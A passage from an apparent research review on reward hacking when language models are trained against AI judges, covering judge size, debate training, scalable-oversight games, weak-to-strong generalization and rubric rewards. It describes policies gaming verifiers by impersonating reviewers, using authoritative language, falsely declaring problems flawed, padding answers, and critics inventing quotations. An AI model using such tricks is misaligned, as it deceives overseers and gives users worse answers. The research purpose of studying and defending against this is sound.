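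In every family, the larger judge had the lower plateau in training. Among the Qwen judges, the plateau fell by 0.16 when the judge doubled from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 per doubling between 3 and 7 billion, even though the gain per doubling in AUC on fixed answers shrank by about two thirds. The first drop may be smaller partly because the 1.5-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting nearly everything, so $h$ could not reflect how much worse it was than the 3-billion one.

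The other families gained less, about 0.11 per doubling for Llama and 0.05 for OLMo-2. In both families, the smaller and larger judges came from different releases, so they differed in more than size.

The judge's model family mattered about as much as its size. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. That 0.48 spread is slightly larger than the gain from replacing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion one. True accuracy also varied with the judge. After 150 steps, the small policy still solved 33% of held-out problems with the largest Qwen judge, but only 21% with the largest OLMo-2 judge and 2% with the smallest. Both policies were Qwen models, so the ranking of families might change with a policy from another family.

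Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluently written and contained ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220, the first error was a wrong plan for the problem in 127 answers and an arithmetic slip in 54.

### The same judge with a stronger policy

If the gap account is right, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy should hack a given judge sooner and more deeply than the 0.5-billion one. Wang trained both policies against four of the judges.

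| Judge | Step at which $h$ reached 0.3, 0.5B policy | Same, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

With three of the four judges, the stronger policy took longer to reach the threshold and had a slightly or clearly lower plateau. With the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the stronger policy appeared to reach a threshold of 0.5 much sooner (step 90 instead of step 192), but 0.5 is just above this judge's plateau, so small fluctuations determine when a run crosses it. The difference in plateaus also disappeared once Wang corrected for right answers that the answer-checking program had misread.

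Wang had also picked out two comparisons in advance in which the accounts disagree. They rely on a measure of the capability gap,

$$\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1 - \text{AUC}} - \log\frac{a}{1 - a},$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy before training. The gap is large when the judge separates right from wrong answers well and the policy solves few problems.

The first comparison is between the small policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge (a gap of 2.40) and the large policy with the 7-billion-parameter one (a gap of 1.49). The smaller judge has the bigger lead over its policy, both in this measure and in parameters, so under the gap account it should resist hacking for at least as long. Instead, $h$ reached 0.5 at about step 26 with the small policy, compared with step 90 with the large one, and the plateau was twice as high (0.82 against 0.41). When $h$ reached 0.3, the small policy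 had also moved less than half as far from its starting point, measured by KL, as the large policy had.

In the second comparison, the judge's lead over the policy was 1.76 for the small policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 0.99 for the large policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge. $h$ reached 0.5 at step 19 with the small policy and at step 37 with the large one. In both comparisons, $h$ took longer to reach 0.5 with the better judge, although that judge's lead was smaller.

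### Why 12 pairings can't settle the matter

Across all 12 pairings, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and the interval included zero. These results favor the judge account only tentatively, because the difference between the two correlations has an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The results for onset were weaker still, since neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

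The capability gap and the AUC are almost the same measure. The gap is a transformed AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy, so both measures rank the judges identically for any one policy. Seven pairings used the small policy and five used the large one, and only comparisons between those groups can distinguish the two accounts. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the intervals are narrower than they would be for 12 independent results.

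The experiment also contains almost no cases of a policy much more capable than its judge. The only judge smaller than its policy was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Wang paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It solved 58.5% of the held-out problems against the policy's 61%, so it was hardly weaker. The policy fooled it about as quickly as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the plateau could not show any effect of the capability gap.

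Other experiments mostly favor the judge account, at least when the capability gap between verifier and policy is modest. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized about equally against the same reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues observed the same pattern of exploitation with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under one weak verifier. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, making answer-only judges larger kept helping even after they were larger than the policy, although larger policies peaked earlier against one reasoning judge.

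The policy still influences which flaw gets exploited. Lyu and colleagues could predict the first flaw exploited by multiplying how often the untrained policy produces a given trick by how often the judge accepts it. A more capable policy may produce different tricks, so it could find a flaw that a weaker policy would never have found.

### Room for error

A stronger policy can even be less exposed on a given task, because it gives fewer wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derived a simple limit. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, and let FPR and FNR be the judge's rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The share of answers that the judge accepts then exceeds the policy's true accuracy by

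$$(1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

A policy that is right 84% of the time can inflate its apparent accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, while one that is right 21% of the time can inflate it by up to 79.

Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to GSM8K problems and then train to prefer the ones it had accepted. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, its accuracy stayed near 20% while the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%. When it could reason, its accuracy started at 84% on a related set of problems, and its acceptance rate was inflated by only 9 points after training. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were fewer wrong answers to accept. Developers also tend to move stronger policies to harder tasks, where accuracy is low again.

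Making the judge larger than the policy did not close the gap. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, 3.5 times the policy's size, accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before the policy's training and 77% afterwards, although the policy had never trained against it. Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the policy had found mistakes that many models accept.

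Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate could be at most about 7%. In an even stricter version, used as the training reward, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

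Having a judge solve the problem before grading helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had a judge choose the best of 16 programs, then compared the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs with their true pass rate. Writing its own solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 percentage points, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. A judge that checks by solving would also reject correct answers to problems beyond its ability, so a policy that had become more capable than the judge would earn little reward for solving them.

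### A judge that the policy outgrows

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the case that Wang's experiment mostly leaves out. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's verdicts. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used only to measure results. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

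The reward for an answer was the share of eight independent verdicts in its favour. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. When trained on the answer key instead, the same policy reached 77.3%.

The policy's main exploit was to impersonate the judge or another reviewer in commentary added to its solutions. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language or declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

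These exploits carried over easily to new problems. A policy trained with the answer key as the reward did much better on its training problems than on the validation problems, but the difference was small when the judge was the reward. A comment that impersonates the judge works on any question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A policy could therefore learn to hack in general from even a few problems where hacking is rewarded.

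Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the policy hacked it faster. The number of parameters did not change, so the result shows the value of letting the judge reason rather than the value of size. It fits both accounts, because the change both made the judge worse and widened the policy's lead. The paper says hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, but it includes no run with a stronger judge.

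In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are more pessimistic than either account. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless the training includes something to prevent this. If so, a more capable judge only delays reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' answer-only judges fit this view, since every policy eventually hacked them. With Wang's largest Qwen judge, $h$ levelled off at 0.37, but those runs used small policies and lasted at most 250 steps, so they don't rule this view out.

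### Using the policy's ability to help the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested debate. After the policy writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. If the solution earns the reward $r$, the critic earns $1 - r$. One model is trained in both roles, so as it gets better at solving problems, it may also get better at finding mistakes. After training, the developer uses only the solutions.

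With debate, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. This recovers 45% of the distance between the peak without a critic and the peak with the answer key:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

The higher peak adds only two percentage points of accuracy. The stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train past that point.

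Debate also made up for some of the judge's weakness. With the weakened judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the policy reply to the critic helped further, making the policy almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic. With the normal judge, which was already doing well, the reply did not help further.

The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. These accusations made the reward less accurate, but the policy could still counter them by writing solutions that were harder to attack.

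The comparison pools three runs without debate and four with it, and only one run used the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. Debate also trained more slowly, with a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch used to train the policy to solve problems.

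*When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debate on code and logic, without training. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. This suggests that a policy more capable than its judge could be an advantage, provided that the critic uses its ability to find real errors and the judge can follow the argument.

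### Oversight as a contest of skills

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled how likely a weaker system is to oversee a stronger one successfully. Language models played games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and each model received a separate rating for each role in each game. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating $E_G$ and the Houdini's rating $E_H$, by the same Elo formula that Raychev and colleagues used for their policies. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins 9% of the time.

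The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, for which they used Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the system has mastered it. On the rising part,

$$E_G = a_G + m_G\, g_G, \qquad E_H = a_H + m_H\, g_H,$$

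where $g_G$ and $g_H$ are the general abilities of the two players, and the slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$ say how much ability helps in each role.

Both accounts of hacking are special cases of this model. If the slopes are equal, the outcome depends only on the difference $g_G - g_H$, as in the gap account. If $m_H$ is zero, a more capable Houdini plays no better, and only the Guard's ability matters, as in the judge account. Engels and colleagues found that the slopes vary between games.

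| Game | Guard's task | Effect of a more capable Guard | Effect of a more capable Houdini | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | Better | Little change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Better | Better, but less so | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Slightly better | Much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Better | Little change | 9.4% |

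The last column gives the estimated chance of success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability. The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. The Backdoor Code result may exaggerate the danger of a capable opponent. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those written by less capable models.

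The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability. If Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed only 6% of the time, because both have to succeed. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%.

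The models in these games were prompted without further training, so a Houdini that lost could not adjust its approach. A policy in reinforcement learning makes thousands of attempts and learns to repeat whatever earned reward. The slopes show that the capability gap matters more in some tasks than in others, but the success rates are weak evidence of how long a judge could avoid being fooled by a policy trained against it.

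### Learning from a weak supervisor's labels

An older line of research is more optimistic about weak supervisors, but it studied a different kind of training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved:

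$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the result is 50%. (Kenton and colleagues borrowed the idea for their 45%, but they started from the policy trained without debate instead of the weak model.)

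The strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that reinforced its own confident predictions. Strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does. On chess puzzles, larger strong models recovered less of the gap when trained on the same supervisor's labels.

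Burns and colleagues did see strong models learn their supervisors' mistakes. When the capability gap was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived bounds that suggest the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit the strong model's performance, and that too much training on weak labels does harm. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tried to improve the supervisor by having two copies of the strong model argue for opposing answers and giving their arguments to the weak model during its training.

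None of this shows that a weak judge can safely provide the reward for a stronger policy. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the examples were fixed before training, and the student could not change which ones the supervisor got wrong. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong in no clear pattern, a student that learns the general rule will disagree with most of those 100. Pretraining gives a capable student a good idea of the task, so the rule is easier to learn than the mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

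In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the examples that the judge scores. Suppose the policy solves 20% of a set of hard problems, and the judge accepts every correct answer plus every answer with a comment claiming that a reviewer has confirmed it. An attempt without the comment earns an average reward of 0.2, and an attempt with it earns 1. The policy will add the comment more and more often, and the judge's error rate will rise. Even when the policy can solve a problem, training doesn't discourage the exploit, because the reward depends on the judge's approval. Burns and colleagues stated that they did not study the reinforcement learning step and measured only the reward model's accuracy.

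## What hacking remains when the verifier is strong?

Most of the judges that policies have fooled so far were much weaker than the best models available. A stronger verifier should make fewer mistakes, but even a verifier that makes none can reward a bad answer if the grading instructions leave out something important. Gupta and Joshi call this a specification error and note that a better judge can't fix it. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both verifier mistakes and specification errors in the same training runs, using open-ended questions in medicine and science.

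### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each question comes with a rubric, and the verifier decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier says the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. A negative weight marks a fault that the answer should avoid. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

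Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer explains when to seek urgent care (weight 5), gives a correct dose of medicine (weight 3), and recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children (weight −2). An answer that explains when to seek urgent care, gives no dose and doesn't mention aspirin earns $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$. If the verifier wrongly credits the dose, the reward rises to 1. Adding six paragraphs of irrelevant or false material would not change the answer's reward, even with a perfect verifier, because no criterion covers that material.

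In Mahmoud and colleagues' data all the weights were positive, so the reward was simply the weighted share of criteria that the verifier credited.

### How accurately different models apply a rubric

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate verifiers grade an untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They compared each decision with the majority vote of their panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The error columns give errors as a share of all decisions.

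| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
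| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 4.1% |

Only the two GPT-OSS models allow a comparison by size within one family. The larger one has about six times as many total parameters, though active parameters rise only from about 3.6 to 5.1 billion. In medicine, it agreed with the panel 1.7 percentage points more often, or about 0.7 points per doubling of total parameters. Nearly all of that gain came from fewer wrong rejections. Wrong credits, which a policy can exploit, fell only from 5.0% to 4.8%.

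In the GPT-5 series, wrong credits fell much further between the smallest and largest models, from 13.0% to 4.1% in science, but OpenAI has not published their sizes. Size does not predict the order across families. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited seven times as many medical criteria as the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The top models in the table also have little room to improve, since the panel's members agreed with the majority of the other two only 95% to 97% of the time.

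The benefit of size may depend on what the verifier has to check. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared five verifiers with the majority vote of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The correlation with that vote was 0.59 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.61 for GPT-OSS-120B when they judged whether an answer met a criterion, but 0.35 and 0.68 respectively when they judged whether a sentence was factually correct. The best verifier on average, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, narrowly beat Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a slightly older model with more than three times as many total parameters. These figures come from only 40 medical answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap on factual correctness is large.

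### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. In each subject, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against each verifier, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, they measured the exploitation rate on 300 test questions. This rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

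| Subject | Verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training widened the difference between the verifiers. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini gave about twice as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but over the training runs the difference was sevenfold. A test on fixed answers would therefore have understated the value of the better verifier.

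The policy trained with the strong verifier also scored higher on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The untrained policy scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Compared with the untrained policy, the peak gain was about a third larger with the stronger verifier, and the gain at step 450 was about 60% larger.

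The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions gave better answers, according to the panel. But their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points, from near 39%.

These results come from one run per setting and only two training verifiers. The size of GPT-4o-mini is unknown, so the results can't be used to calculate how much protection each doubling of verifier size adds. The panel members are also language models, although the panel's unanimous rejections matched the judgements of medical and science experts about as well as the members' individual decisions did.

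*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with a different gold evaluator. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to hard HealthBench questions. The policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

They then removed a random half of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion would not be rewarded every time. The peak score hardly changed, but the average over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria, compared with 40% without the change. Randomizing the criteria slowed the damage but did not make up for the weak verifier.

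### The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for instance by explaining two items when the criterion required three. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic but did not make the specific claim the criterion required.

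These shares were almost the same for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones might therefore help with either verifier, though the experiments did not test this.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers $y$ to each question $x$, and calculated

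$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big].$$

Here $C$ is the rubric and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy gives the answer, first without the rubric and then with it. As $\Delta$ rises towards zero, the policy is learning to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until about the end of training, so it could not be used to detect that the policy had stopped improving.

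A developer can use this to tell when the policy has stopped getting better at satisfying the rubric, but not whether satisfying the rubric makes an answer better.

### Adding a known flaw to a judge

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so a comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of any one error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this by adding a known bias to a judge. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and another checks for a single irrelevant feature, such as praise for the answer itself. The reward is

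$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The rubric and the clean judge stayed the same in every run on a given dataset, so the comparison separates judge error from gaps in the rubric.

The table shows when hacking began (onset) and how the policies later scored on tests of medical conversation (HealthBench) and instruction following (IFBench). Onset is the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

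| Feature rewarded by mistake | Onset, medicine | HealthBench | Onset, instructions | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 | Never | – |
| A particular format | Never | – | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 478 | 23.7 |

Before training, the policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. A single flaw could leave it worse off than it was before training, even with a judge several times its size. Self-praise was the last of the exploited biases to take hold on both datasets, but it did the most damage. The policy never exploited two of the eight biases, possibly because it rarely produced the features they favored by chance. It exploited biases sooner when they favored features that already tended to appear in good answers.

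The added bonus is cruder than most natural errors, because it raises the score of every answer that has the feature by the same large amount. The clean judge also has its own biases, which were present in every run. CHERRL shows how much harm one judge error can do, but not how often a strong judge makes such errors.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the trained medical policy seemed to get worse in ways that the rubric did not measure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

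| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style feature. Only 8.6% depends on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. A policy can therefore gain a lot by adding material and lose very little if the material is unnecessary or wrong.

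The trained policy behaved as this predicts. By weight, it met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more errors mostly because its answers were longer. The scale for factual correctness counted errors without adjusting for the number of claims, so an answer with five false claims got the lowest score whether it made ten claims or fifty.

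A gap in the rubric can also reward a false claim directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one example, an answer that gave a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest one.

A stronger verifier reduced the loss of quality, even though it could not add missing criteria. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.95 with the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. One explanation is that a verifier that credits loosely related text also rewards padding. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Even the science policy trained with the strong verifier, which had the smallest loss, won only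 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

### How reliable is the verdict without a rubric?

The judges who worked without a rubric still had instructions that may have favoured the untrained policy. They were told to give separate ratings for conciseness and relevance, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. A reader who cares more about completeness might choose differently.

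The wording of the instructions can greatly affect the results. Ryu and colleagues found that one of their experimental policies beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under the same instructions and 88.6% under a different set. They did not report how a policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward did under the second set, so it is unclear how much of that policy's apparent decline depends on the wording.

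A separate experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), supports the medical result. It trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies on rubrics with three random seeds. Two judges from different companies then compared the trained policies' answers with the untrained model's, again without a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In creative writing, both strongly preferred the trained policy. The evidence that rubric training can make answers worse is therefore fairly strong in medicine and weak in science.

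### Changing the reward and keeping the verifier

If rubrics cause harm by ignoring unnecessary and false material, penalizing that material should help without a larger verifier. Ryu and colleagues tested this with the same 7-billion-parameter policy and medical dataset as Mahmoud and colleagues. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the verifier in every run and GPT-5.4 to compare each trained policy with the untrained one.

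| Reward | Wins against untrained policy | Rubric coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

The two added criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, probably because each was one item on a long list, so a policy could fail both and still earn most of the reward.

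FORK, the reward that Ryu and colleagues designed, makes such failures much more expensive. The verifier splits the answer into sentences and calculates the precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. FORK then combines precision with the rubric coverage $C$:

$$\frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much coverage counts relative to precision, and the run in the table used $\beta = 1$. At that setting, an answer that covers 80% of the rubric with 20% precision earns 0.32, while one with 60% for both earns 0.60. The ordinary reward would rank the first answer higher.

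The improvement is large for a change that doesn't alter the verifier, but the comparison somewhat favours FORK. GPT-5.4 used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which emphasise conciseness and accuracy, much as FORK's reward does. FORK also makes the verifier's task harder, because it must both check facts and decide which sentences are necessary. GPT-OSS-120B was much better than GPT-OSS-20B at both, so a larger verifier may help more with this kind of reward than with an ordinary rubric.

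*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the hacking to a different feature of the reward, which is that it adds up separate criteria. This lets a policy make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In one example, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

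In medicine, training raised the policy's score on ordinary rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then sorted the same training criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Limiting length alone made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1.

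Regrouping the rubric removed about a third of the loss without changing any criteria, which suggests that missing criteria aren't the only cause. They may still explain some of the remaining two thirds. Some of it may also come from addition, because the reward still added up the scores of different groups.

A developer can look for this weakness before training by editing answers and checking how the reward changes. In the medical experiment, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With the regrouped criteria, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.8. Regrouping therefore removed the reward for superficial additions but did not increase the penalty for leaving out the most important advice.

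## When do fewer verifier errors mean less hacking?

Whether fewer verifier errors mean less hacking depends on which errors disappear. GPT-OSS-120B makes fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini, and policies exploited it less. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy hacked the more accurate of two closely related verifiers. In a simplified model of training, hacking is nearly proportional to the verifier's false-positive rate. Real training differs from that model in several ways, so the same reduction in errors can reduce hacking by much more or much less than the model predicts.

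### An idealized case

The following example is an illustration and doesn't describe any experiment. A policy gives three kinds of answer: correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts (hacks), and wrong ones that it rejects. Their shares are $c$, $h$ and $n$. The verifier accepts every correct answer and always makes the same mistakes. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average reward is $c + h$. Suppose each share grows at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average:

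$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\,(1 - c - h), \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = h\,(1 - c - h), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = -n\,(c + h).$$

Biologists use equations of this form to describe natural selection, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives similar ones for GRPO.

Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so they grow at the same proportional rate and the ratio of one to the other never changes. Training only removes the rejected answers. If the policy starts with accuracy $a$ and the verifier accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers, the final share of hacks is

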